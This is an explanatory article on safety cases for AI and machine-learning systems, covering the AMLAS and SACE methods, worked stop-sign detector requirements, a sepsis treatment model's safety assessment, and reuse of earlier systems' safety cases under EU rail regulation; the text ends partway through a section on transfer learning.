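# Safety assurance across the AI lifecycle: how safety cases organise the work, its reviews and the lessons of earlier systems

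## Safety cases and the stages of an AI project

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or operates the system writes the safety case, and people outside the team, often a regulator or a customer, examine it. Companies have long prepared safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore oil platforms. Developers now prepare them for AI as well, especially where a wrong output can injure somebody, such as in a car that has to detect pedestrians or in software that recommends drug doses.

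*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates safety cases to 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. They were part of a shift in how the state regulated dangerous industries, from prescribing rules and checking compliance to setting goals and requiring each company to show how its own plant met them. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules fall behind in an industry that changes quickly. Other industries adopted the approach after later disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and construction, for high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

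### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Annexe 5*, a guide from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines the parts of an assurance case, a wider term than "safety case" that also covers arguments about fairness and other qualities. A claim states that the system has some property. Evidence is the recorded information that backs the claim, such as test results or design documents, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Context specifies what the claim's words mean and where the claim applies. An assumption is a statement taken as true without further backing.

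Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a small example, a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The first layer of its safety case looks like this:

- Claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - Context: the pump is the device in the design document, as the factory ships it. Routine use means use according to the user's guide. Adequately safe means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
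  - Argument: take each hazard in the hazard log (the maintained record of hazards and the measures against them) and show that the design deals with it.
    - Sub-claim: the pump adequately addresses the risk of dangerously low blood sugar.
    - Sub-claim: the same for dangerously high blood sugar.
    - Sub-claim: the same for infection.

Engineers split each sub-claim again until the statements are small enough to support with a document or a test. Hawkins traces one branch down to its evidence. The top claim covers only routine use, so somebody has to show that staff use the pump as instructed. Three claims support this: a manual defines correct use, users have been trained, and independent checkers audit what happens on the wards. The evidence for these claims is the manual, the training records and the audit reports, some of which cannot exist until hospitals have the pump. Claims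 can also depend on assumptions. An engineer who claims a certain failure rate for a component may be assuming that technicians service it at certain intervals, and if they stop, the claim loses its support.

Safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that good evidence makes the top claim probable but not certain. A reviewer's job is largely to judge how probable it is.

Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, a claim is called a "goal", the way of splitting it into smaller claims is a "strategy", and an item of evidence is a "solution". One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another means "in the context of". The reader starts at the top and checks at every level whether the goals underneath, if all true, would establish the goal above.

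An argument pattern is a diagram of this kind with blanks in it. One pattern for machine learning opens with the claim that "{ML component}" satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment, and a team building a car fills the blank with "the object detection component". Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that reusing an argument saves effort and spreads good practice, but can be dangerous when the argument does not fit the new system. A pattern at least shows engineers which parts they have to fill in for their own system.

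### Why engineers build the case during the project

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan. The aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the key dangers and was, in effect, just paperwork. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that the RAF would not have lost the aircraft if its authors had prepared it with proper care.

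Hawkins sees the same faults in safety cases more widely, and finds that Nancy Leveson, the best-known sceptic of safety cases, criticises them too. One is after-the-fact assurance, in which engineers write the argument that a system is safe only after they have finished it, too late to influence the design. Another is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and passing over the rest. Writing the argument late makes this bias worse, because the organisation has already spent its money and wants to hear that the product is safe.

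Hawkins's remedy is for the people writing the safety argument to challenge it as they write. After each layer, they list what could make it false. For the pump, they find five challenges, including a report of allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. The log does not include this hazard, so the engineers add it, and the top claim gains a fourth sub-claim. If the design can still change, they can also choose a different material. Outside reviewers look for such challenges too, ideally at the project's milestones as well as at its end. The reasoning is persuasive, but Hawkins has so far shown the method only on this simplified example and leaves trials on more complex systems to later work.

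In conventional software, a written specification describes what the program should do, and a reviewer can compare the code with it. Developers who use machine learning to detect pedestrians have no such description of a pedestrian. They have a large collection of labelled images from which the model learns, and as Paterson and colleagues put it, the data sets replace the detailed specification. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) note in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that developers find this convenient because the data seem to contain the requirements already. But it is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, because the data may contain few examples of the situations that matter for safety, and nobody has written down what the model should do in them.

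Much of the evidence therefore concerns the history of the project. An assessor will want to know who labelled the images, which ones the team discarded and why, and whether the developers ever saw the verification data, which was meant to be kept from them and used to check the finished model. The assessor can answer these questions from records made at the time, but mostly not by inspecting the finished model.

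### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for developing a machine-learning component and its safety argument together. It divides the work into six stages. The table follows the 2021 guidance, except for the deployment stage, which Paterson and colleagues revised in 2025.

| Stage | What enters | Work in the stage | Evidence that leaves |
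|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Engineers decide which safety requirements the component has to meet | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | The allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | Engineers turn them into measurable targets for performance and robustness, then check the targets by expert review or simulation | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results |
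| 3. Data | Machine-learning safety requirements | The team specifies what the data must cover, gathers three separate data sets and checks them | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team produced them; validation results |
| 4. Learning | Machine-learning safety requirements; development and internal test data | Developers train candidate models, test them and select one | The model; a development log; internal test results |
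| 5. Verification | The model; its safety requirements; verification data | People independent of the developers test the model on unseen data and, where feasible, prove properties of it mathematically | Verification results; a log that includes the measures taken to keep the data from the developers |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; specification of the target hardware and software | Engineers record their assumptions about the target platform, check them and test the component in place | Log of assumptions; platform validation report; integration test plan and results |

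Each stage also takes an argument pattern as input, and the last activity of the stage is to fill in the pattern with the evidence the stage has produced. The six completed arguments together form the safety case for the component. The process involves a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the part of an emergency-braking system that recognises pedestrians, counts 34 artefacts in the process.

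York's researchers wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into service, and did not have large language models in mind. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists published applications on its page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, including satellite detection of wildfires, pedestrian braking and the treatment of sepsis. The sepsis system recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned by reinforcement learning (from rewards rather than labels), so the method can be applied somewhat beyond supervised learning. According to Paterson and colleagues, the significant difficulty in the sepsis work was in the first two stages. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was before they could write a requirement against it.

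### How a late finding sends work back

Teams usually go through the numbered stages more than once. How far back they have to go depends on what they find.

If internal tests in stage 4 show that an image classifier fails more often in bright sunlight, for example, the developers might go back to stage 3 to collect more sunlit images. It is hard to see what to change inside a trained model, so developers often fix it by changing the training data, whereas in conventional software they would look for the faulty lines of code.

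Verification can send a team back to earlier stages. Paterson and colleagues describe an object detector that has to recognise stop signs. Its testers thicken simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its target. If the fog at that point is thicker than any the car will meet in normal operation, the engineers can argue that the requirement holds. Otherwise, they may have to revise the robustness requirement in stage 2, gather foggy images in stage 3, then train and verify again. The testers also have to be careful about what they tell the developers, who can correct the model's failures on specific images without fixing the general weakness if they learn which images it failed on.

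The longest return to earlier stages starts after release. A decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer was already in clinical trials and clinical use when its developers found a hazard that nobody had identified at the design stage. The tool could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on its map. This result would have counted as a success if only correct classifications were measured. The team therefore re-examined the original hazard analysis, which feeds stage 1, and so potentially everything that rested on it.

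### Starting before the requirements exist

AMLAS takes system safety requirements as its input, so it starts after someone has decided to build the system and chosen the problem it should solve. The project lifecycle of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, starts earlier, with project planning and problem formulation, when a team can still decide against using a learned model.

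The institute has also worked with York to develop the TEA Platform, a tool for writing assurance cases. *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes the familiar structure of a goal claim at the top, claims about particular properties beneath it and evidence at the base, but the goals include fairness and explainability as well as safety. A case study on the British government's website, *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, recommends starting early in design and notes that the approach can take a lot of time and organisational capacity. The platform offers templates and a community in which users work out what counts as good evidence for a claim, whereas AMLAS prescribes the artefacts for each stage. That prescription is probably worth having for a safety-critical component, but it does not help a team decide whether to build the component at all.

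### From the component to the whole system

Whether a component is safe depends on the system it is part of. In the stop-sign example, the requirement is to detect the sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. The detector can miss one frame in twenty because the car's camera captures each sign in many frames, which gives the car several chances to react. A second sensor that does not depend on machine learning could further reduce the car's reliance on the detector.

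For this reason, the top claim in AMLAS depends on the assumption that the system's safety engineers correctly identified the requirements they gave to the component. The component's safety case contains no support for this assumption. If a requirement is wrong, the developers could meet it perfectly and the car would still be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the full argument for the assumption in the safety case for the overall system.

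*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is York's companion method for that larger case. It starts from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and splits this claim into safety inside the defined operating context and safety when the system strays outside it. For the first part, engineers identify the hazardous scenarios, specify how the system must behave to control them, and break that specification down through the subsystems. They use AMLAS for any component that uses machine learning. SACE has eight stages and its own loops back to earlier ones, since design work may reveal hazards that the first analysis missed. All of its activities take place before deployment.

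The two methods fit together well in theory, but Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, find gaps that engineers have to close before they can assure autonomous AI systems to the level of integrity they expect of conventional ones.

The BIG argument (for balanced, integrated and grounded) places both methods in a wider framework with four parts. The first, an ethics argument, addresses trade-offs between safety and other values such as privacy and fairness. The second covers the whole product or service, using patterns from SACE, and the third covers models trained for one purpose, using patterns from AMLAS. The fourth covers general-purpose models, which developers train without a final system in mind, and draws its evidence from capability evaluations, independent audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model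 misbehave). Habli and colleagues want engineers to be able to trace a concern from one part to another. In the sepsis system, for example, a doctor's concern about giving a patient with high blood pressure a drug that raises it further becomes a penalty in the model's training.

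## Problem formulation and safety requirements

A team can write sound safety requirements for a system that should not be built. Before writing any, it therefore has to ask whether a learned model would do the task better than a simpler method, and who would suffer from the model's mistakes.

### Whether AI should do the task

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) turns these early questions into a grading scheme for assessors from outside the project. The assessors interview the people involved, collect documents and grade the project on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic gets one grade for the team's process and another for the outcome, since a team can study the alternatives diligently and still choose a system that is no better than current practice. The table shows the lowest and highest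 process levels for eight topics. A ninth topic is documentation.

| Topic | A team at the lowest level | A team at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Has not considered what the system is for | Has named the main use and users and ranked its goals |
| Alternatives | Has considered neither the existing approach nor a simpler one | Has explored non-AI options in depth and knows what AI would add |
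| Technical feasibility | Has not considered computing, software, staff or cost | Has considered them for development, deployment and maintenance |
| Organisational feasibility | Has not asked how people do the task today | Has approval to fit the system into existing work, or to change that work |
| Risks and harms | Has considered none | Has considered misuse, unintended uses and whether the system favours some groups |
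| External impact | Has not looked outside the organisation | Has considered who gains and who loses, how this changes over time and how to measure it |
| Stakeholders | Has consulted nobody | Has involved every relevant group and given each a way to comment later |
| Problem formulation | Has not deliberately chosen a technical version of the problem | Has compared several versions and done preliminary work before choosing |

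The row on alternatives matters most for safety, because the surest way to control a model's hazards is not to use the model. To get beyond the lowest level, a team has to use the existing approach as a baseline. The next level also requires some simple non-AI options. For a car that has to obey stop signs, one option would be a surveyed map of sign positions. The map needs no image recognition, but it misses any sign added since the survey. A manufacturer might use both, so that the car relies less on the detector.

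The choice of technical problem affects which hazards engineers will face. A hospital that wants fewer deaths from sepsis could use a model to predict which patients will deteriorate or to recommend drug doses. A wrong prediction might delay treatment, whereas a wrong dose can harm the patient directly.

Kim and colleagues list six groups for the assessor to consider: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. The last group is easy to leave out. For the car, it includes pedestrians and the driver behind, who did not buy the product. Teams also neglect end-users. An employee at one company where the researchers tried the framework recalled "building something that no one was asking for".

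The scheme has some weaknesses as a safety tool. The top grades depend on words such as "sufficient", which two assessors may read differently. The outcome row for stakeholders also seems to contain a wording error, because its top grade describes a team that left out all the input it received. Finally, the scheme gives every topic equal weight, which is reasonable for a framework that has to cover any kind of AI system. But when a system could kill somebody, a failing grade on alternatives or risks is a good reason to stop, even if the documentation is good.

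### The system boundary and the operating domain

AMLAS applies once the team has decided to use a machine learning model. In its first stage, engineers describe the whole system, its operating environment and the task of the learned component. They define that task without referring to machine learning. For example, a stop sign detector has to find signs early enough for the car to stop, whatever technology it uses.

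Hawkins and colleagues give the example of software that looks for cancer in X-ray images. The engineers have to record which X-ray machines supply the images, when the software is used in the patient's care, and how closely an independent clinician examines its output. The same model would need stricter requirements in a clinic where nobody checked its diagnoses.

Engineers can set less demanding requirements for a model if it has a backup. They should be more cautious about relying on a person as the backup than on a second sensor, because people tend to accept a machine's output (automation bias). Defining the system's boundary is particularly hard in hospitals because, according to Paterson and colleagues, people in health care rarely define where one system, service or care pathway ends and the next begins.

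A car's operating domain includes road types, weather, speeds and local road signs. For a model used in a hospital, the domain can also include policy. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to each hospital's rules for admission to intensive care, which vary with demand and the number of beds. A hospital that changed these rules would therefore change the model's operating domain, even if the software stayed the same.

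Nobody has a reliable way to show that a description of an open environment is complete. Paterson and colleagues say this problem is still being researched. They recommend that safety engineers and model developers write the description together, so that neither group makes assumptions that would invalidate the safety case.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the component

After drawing the boundary, engineers trace how an error by the component could lead to harm. They can take some of the hazards from the records of earlier systems. Paterson and colleagues describe several ways the sign detector could cause harm. It could miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It could detect a sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway but get its position wrong, so that the car stops abruptly on the main carriageway. It could also mistake a stop sign for a give-way sign.

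The engineers then need a level of risk that they can accept. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for it: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and users. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues suggest a careful and competent human driver as the yardstick. From there the derivation has four steps:

1. Decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
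2. Estimate how many it will meet in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
3. Convert that chance into a share of video frames, using the camera's frame rate and the rule by which the car's decision software accepts that a sign is there.
4. Work out how far away the detector has to find the sign, from the car's top speed and its braking in the worst road conditions.

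As a hypothetical example, suppose the car meets 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles and the engineers accept one missed sign every 10,000 miles. The car may then miss at most one stop sign in 2,000.

Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements for the detector:

- It must detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
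- The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none must be below 1% in each frame. A car that stops for no reason could be hit from behind, or provoke another driver into overtaking suddenly.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car does not obey a sign meant for another road.

They give these figures to illustrate the method and do not show the calculation behind them. Some of the arithmetic is worth doing, because a reviewer of a real safety case would have to do it.

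### Checking the stop-sign figures

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. For speed v, delay t and deceleration a, this is vt + v²/(2a). With a one-second delay and gentle braking at 2 m/s², a car travelling at 16 m/s (about 58 km/h) covers 16 metres before it brakes and 64 metres while braking, so the 80-metre requirement is enough only up to that speed. At 80 km/h the car would need about 146 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² would raise the limit to about 78 km/h, but passengers would notice the firmer braking, and it might not be possible on a slippery road. The requirement is incomplete without a maximum speed, which has to come from the description of the operating domain.

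Averaging over all the frames within 80 metres is also a problem, because a sign is smallest in the image when it is far away, which is when the car most needs to detect it. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the car approaches at a steady 16 m/s. The camera records 150 frames in the last 80 metres. The detector could miss the first seven and still detect the sign in 95% of the frames, but the car would have travelled almost four metres further before the first detection, and at 16 m/s it has no distance to spare.

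At 30 frames a second, the 1% limit on false detections could still allow 18 a minute. Passengers would not tolerate a car that braked for each one, so later components have to filter them out. If the decision software waited for three consecutive detections, a false alarm would get through only about once in nine hours, provided that errors in different frames were independent, which is unlikely. Paterson and colleagues mention that the detector might mistake trees and advertising boards for a stop sign, and a board that looks like a sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. The engineers therefore have to measure how long such errors last, which the 1% limit does not require.

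The same question of independence affects the 95% figure, with worse consequences. Two very different detectors can both score 95% if the testers pool the frames from all signs. One misses 5% of frames at random, so its chance of missing ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. The other detects nineteen of every twenty signs in every frame but never detects the twentieth, perhaps because the paint has faded. This second detector misses a hundred times as many signs as the one in 2,000 allowed in the invented example above.

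The words "any stop sign" suggest that Paterson and colleagues want 95% for each sign separately, which would rule out the second detector. A safer wording would make this explicit and limit how many frames may pass before the first detection.

### From the component to the model

In the second stage of AMLAS, engineers translate the component's requirements into quantities they can measure on the model's output, because developers cannot train or test a model directly against a requirement such as "detect the sign in time". Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from the output and what the written requirements cover. A driver knows without being told that a sign half hidden by a branch still counts, but engineers have to write that down for a model.

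Safety requirements on the whole system have to be translated into requirements on the machine learning model. For example, a car may need to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. Its model draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person in the image. The requirement on the model is then that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. AMLAS calls for at least two kinds of model requirement. Performance requirements set a target for some measure of the model's output, such as placing a feature within five pixels of its true position. Robustness requirements set out the conditions in which the model must still meet that target, such as a range of lighting or any pose a pedestrian may take.

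For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues choose a single performance measure, mean average precision, and require a score of at least 0.90. The score takes some explaining:

- The testers first decide whether each box is correct. They divide the area that the predicted box and the true box share by the total area that the two cover together. This is the intersection over union, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. A box counts as correct if the figure exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.
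- They then compare precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real signs that it finds. The detector attaches a confidence score to every box. If the testers accept less confident boxes, recall rises and precision usually falls.
- Average precision summarises this trade-off over all levels of confidence. Suppose that there are four signs and the detector returns five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth most confident are correct. Precision on reaching those three boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The sign that it missed scores zero. The average over the four signs is about 0.69.
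- With several kinds of sign, the testers take the mean of the average precision for each kind. Here there is only one kind.

Paterson and colleagues chose this measure because it combines missed signs, false detections and accuracy of position. They add that the engineers must justify the threshold by showing that a model that reaches it also meets the three requirements on the component. A threshold of 0.90 is difficult to justify this way. A detector that finds 90 out of 100 signs, with no false alarms, scores 0.90, so it passes the test on the model but fails the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. If every test image contains a stop sign, the score also provides little evidence about false detections on an empty road.

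Position is harder still. For the safety argument to hold, any box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit must also fail on overlap, but Paterson and colleagues want the engineers to show the converse. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, a box that breaks the limit may still pass. For example, a box centred on the sign but 41% too wide and too tall has an overlap of 0.5. If the car judged distance by the size of the box, it would place a sign at 80 metres about 23 metres too close. The engineers would need either a much stricter threshold, which the requirement as written does not specify, or a separate test of position in metres.

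Hawkins and colleagues had already cautioned against relying on a single measure, because a system can meet its target and still behave in unintended ways. They also point out that some errors are more dangerous than others of the same kind. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 is a nuisance, but one that reads it as 70 could kill someone, and a plain count of errors gives both the same weight. For the stop sign, it is probably safer to keep the three component requirements as separate tests and use mean average precision as a general indicator of quality.

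The robustness requirement is that the model reaches 0.90 across six conditions, with four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for daylight, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. This gives 1,728 combinations, though some will hardly ever occur. The requirement does not specify whether the model must reach 0.90 in each combination or over all of them together. A good overall average could hide a poor result for damaged signs in fog.

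Expert reviewers can check whether the requirements on the model meet the component's needs, or the team can simulate a system that exactly meets those requirements. Simulation would expose the sign that the detector never finds, but only if the simulated detector misses that sign every time instead of missing signs at random.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, explain why the safety case has to include this check. An engineer who replaces "the sensor is reliable" with "the sensor meets these requirements" has changed the claim, so the safety case also needs to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. The stop-sign requirements need more work on all three counts.

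### Defining unsafe treatment for sepsis

Everyone agrees on what a car should do at a stop sign, but doctors often disagree about how to treat sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The traditional treatment aims for a mean arterial blood pressure above 65 mmHg, first with intravenous fluids and then, if necessary, with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. However, *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a growing view that no single target suits every patient, and a continuing debate over the balance between fluids and vasopressors.

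The AI Clinician, the sepsis system, recommends doses of both. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in 2018, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. During training, it received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.

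Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to this system four years later. They could not write a requirement for the correct dose because experts had no consensus on it. Nor was there a good enough simulator in which to look for the limits of safe treatment without putting patients at risk. They therefore defined doses that were clearly wrong. Clinicians drew on their own judgement and the literature to describe extreme underdosing and overdosing, and refined the definitions over several rounds. They could use only what the hospital records contained. The result was four scenarios:

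| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | How often doctors did this | Doubt about the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 54% of 29,089 cases | Low blood pressure has no clear threshold |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% of 118,869 cases | Some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need high pressure |
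| No fluids | Pressure of 55 mmHg or less, and central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | 54% of 661 cases | Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a poor guide to fluid volume |
| Maximum fluids (over 240 mL an hour) | Pressure of at least 75 mmHg, central venous pressure of at least 15 mmHg and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 37% of 9,409 cases | Central venous pressure has no clear threshold for excess fluid |

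The table shows why the first two stages of AMLAS were so difficult here. A doctor at the bedside can decide that a patient has had too much fluid without naming a number, but the engineers had to choose one, and any choice was open to dispute. The researchers therefore repeated their comparison of doctors and the AI over a range of blood-pressure thresholds.

The third column raises doubts about the definitions. Either doctors left dangerously low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, or the definition includes many decisions that they had good reasons for. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some were probably dying patients whom the researchers had tried to exclude. The records did not contain the doctors' reasons. Records can also lack facts about the patient. *Artificial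 Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that no device records. A system that lacks this information may recommend more fluid when any clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth, withholding fluids. The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. Doctors had made one of the four unsafe decisions at 2.2% of the data points in the training data. The retrained model did so at 1.9%, a relative reduction of 12%.

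This improvement is modest for decisions that the researchers call "obviously" dangerous, which the retrained model still recommended 18,929 times. A penalty in training makes the model less likely to recommend a decision but does not rule it out. If the system must never recommend the maximum fluid dose to a patient with signs of fluid overload, the engineers also need a check outside the model that blocks the dose. The study covered only these four scenarios and left other known hazards for later, such as giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure. It did not measure what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions.

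### What followed the sepsis study

The 2022 study tested doses on old records, with no doctor deciding whether to follow them. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a member of the research team playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and saw a dose recommendation for each one. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, by a definition that followed the earlier study. The researchers wrote all the recommendations, so the experiment tested the doctors and not the AI Clinician.

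The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to give the dose automatically, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. Engineers need figures like these when they decide how much to rely on human oversight in the first stage of AMLAS. If physicians are the only safeguard, roughly one unsafe dose in six gets past the first physician, even in a quiet simulation with no time pressure. The true proportion may be higher, because the unsafe doses in the simulation were extreme and so relatively easy to spot.

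Imperial College London also registered *AI Clinician XP2*, a study of the AI Clinician running in real time in intensive care, with 64 planned participants. According to the trials directory MedPath, clinicians at two London hospital trusts would say whether each suggested dose was appropriate and whether they would intervene if a machine gave it automatically. The registry entry dates from February 2023, when the study was due to start, and lists its status as unknown.

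There is still little evidence on how systems of this kind perform in patient care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, found that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment came from old records, and concluded that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026) reported on a sepsis model whose recommendations had looked better than doctors' decisions in tests on past cases. On written descriptions of complex cases, the model tended to do worse than the doctors, who themselves made poor decisions more often than not. Doctors who saw the model's advice did no better or worse than those who did not.

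## Using earlier safety cases to find the risks of a new system

Most new systems share something with earlier ones. A self-driving car has a lot in common with a self-driving truck, and a hospital's new software usually replaces something that did much the same job. Engineers can therefore start from an earlier system, called the reference system, and work out which of its hazards the new one shares. In the insulin-pump example, the engineers' hazard log had missed allergic reactions, and they learned about them from a report on earlier pumps.

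Comparing a new system with an earlier one saves work, but it also makes it easy to assume the new system is safe because the old one was. Similar assumptions contributed to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the RAF's Nimrod XV230 in 2006.

### Comparing the systems hazard by hazard

A careful comparison has five steps:

1. Choose a reference system that does a similar job in similar conditions, and record why. Otherwise a team can simply pick the system with the best record.
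2. Collect its hazard log, the assumptions in its safety case, its incident reports and its operating record, including where it ran and in which version.
3. List the differences in function, environment, users and technology.
4. Go through the old hazard log with this list and mark each hazard as unchanged, changed or gone. Then add the new hazards that the differences create.
5. Analyse the changed and new hazards afresh. For the unchanged ones, check that the new system has the same measures against them.

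The assumptions in step 2 are easy to overlook. Suppose a manufacturer adapts a hospital infusion pump for home use with few changes. The old safety case assumed that a nurse would hear the alarm, but at home the patient may be asleep and alone. Engineers who looked only at the hazard log might mark "alarm fails to sound" as unchanged and miss the greater danger that the alarm sounds and nobody hears it.

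Incident reports show how the earlier system failed in practice, and testers can use them to choose test cases. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add verification images that combine conditions known to trouble human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Comparing a new system with an earlier one cannot reveal a hazard that the engineers of both systems have missed, so the team also needs some analysis that starts from the new system alone.

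### When European rail law accepts a comparison

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets legal conditions for comparisons of this kind. It applies to significant changes to a railway. The company making the change must identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard and show that the risk is acceptable, either by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body checks the work but may not dictate which method the company uses.

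A reference system has to meet at least four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the company wants to make the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It works under similar operational conditions.
- It works under similar environmental conditions.

If the reference system meets these conditions, the company may treat the risks from the hazards that system covers as acceptable, without estimating them again. It can take safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or safety records, and it enters them in its own hazard log. It can also limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference system is relevant and finding how the new system differs from it.

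Where the new system differs from the reference system, the company has to show that it is at least as safe. The original comparison is not enough for this, so the company needs a second reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate of the risk. If it still cannot show equal safety, it has to add safety measures for the differences.

The first condition rules out an old design that no authority would approve today, however long it has run. The other three depend on the word "similar", which the regulation does not define, and none of them mentions technology. Suppose a railway replaces the driver's lookout with a neural network that detects obstacles. The network makes different mistakes from a driver. The railway should therefore treat the technology as a difference and show equal safety by other means, even if the old arrangement appears to meet all four conditions because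 the function, route and weather stay the same.

The regulation is stricter about reusing an assessor's verdict. The company must show that it will use the same system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions as in the first assessment, not merely similar ones. If it does, a second assessment body may not reopen the completed safety assessment.

The Commission amended the regulation in 2015 but did not change the conditions for reference systems. The European Union Agency for Railways still presents the regulation as the current rule on its page *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*.

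### A truck's sign detector in a car

Paterson and colleagues suggest starting the car's stop-sign detector from a neural network that an autonomous truck has used. In this method, called transfer learning, developers keep the weights (the numbers the network learned in training) and continue training on images for the new task. The researchers reason that the two vehicles meet similar driving scenes, so the truck's weights should be close to the ones the car needs.

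This is a good reason to expect faster training, but a weaker one to expect a safe car. The engineers still have to go through the differences. The example below uses invented figures for two vehicles to show how.

**Camera height.** Suppose the truck's camera is 2.5 metres above the road, level with the centre of a typical stop sign, and the car's is at 1.3 metres. From 80 metres away the two views are almost the same, because the car's camera is less than one degree below the sign. At 10 metres the angle is about seven degrees, so the sign appears higher in the image than it ever did for the truck. Parked vehicles matter more, because a van two metres tall can block the car's view of the sign's centre but not the truck's. If the car is 80 metres from the sign, a van in the line of sight hides the centre when it is within about 46 metres of the car. Images from the truck would contain few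 signs hidden in this way.

Two cameras with the same resolution can still give the detector very different amounts of detail if their lenses differ. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a sign 75 centimetres across and 80 metres away is about 16 pixels wide through a 60-degree lens but only 9 through a 90-degree lens.

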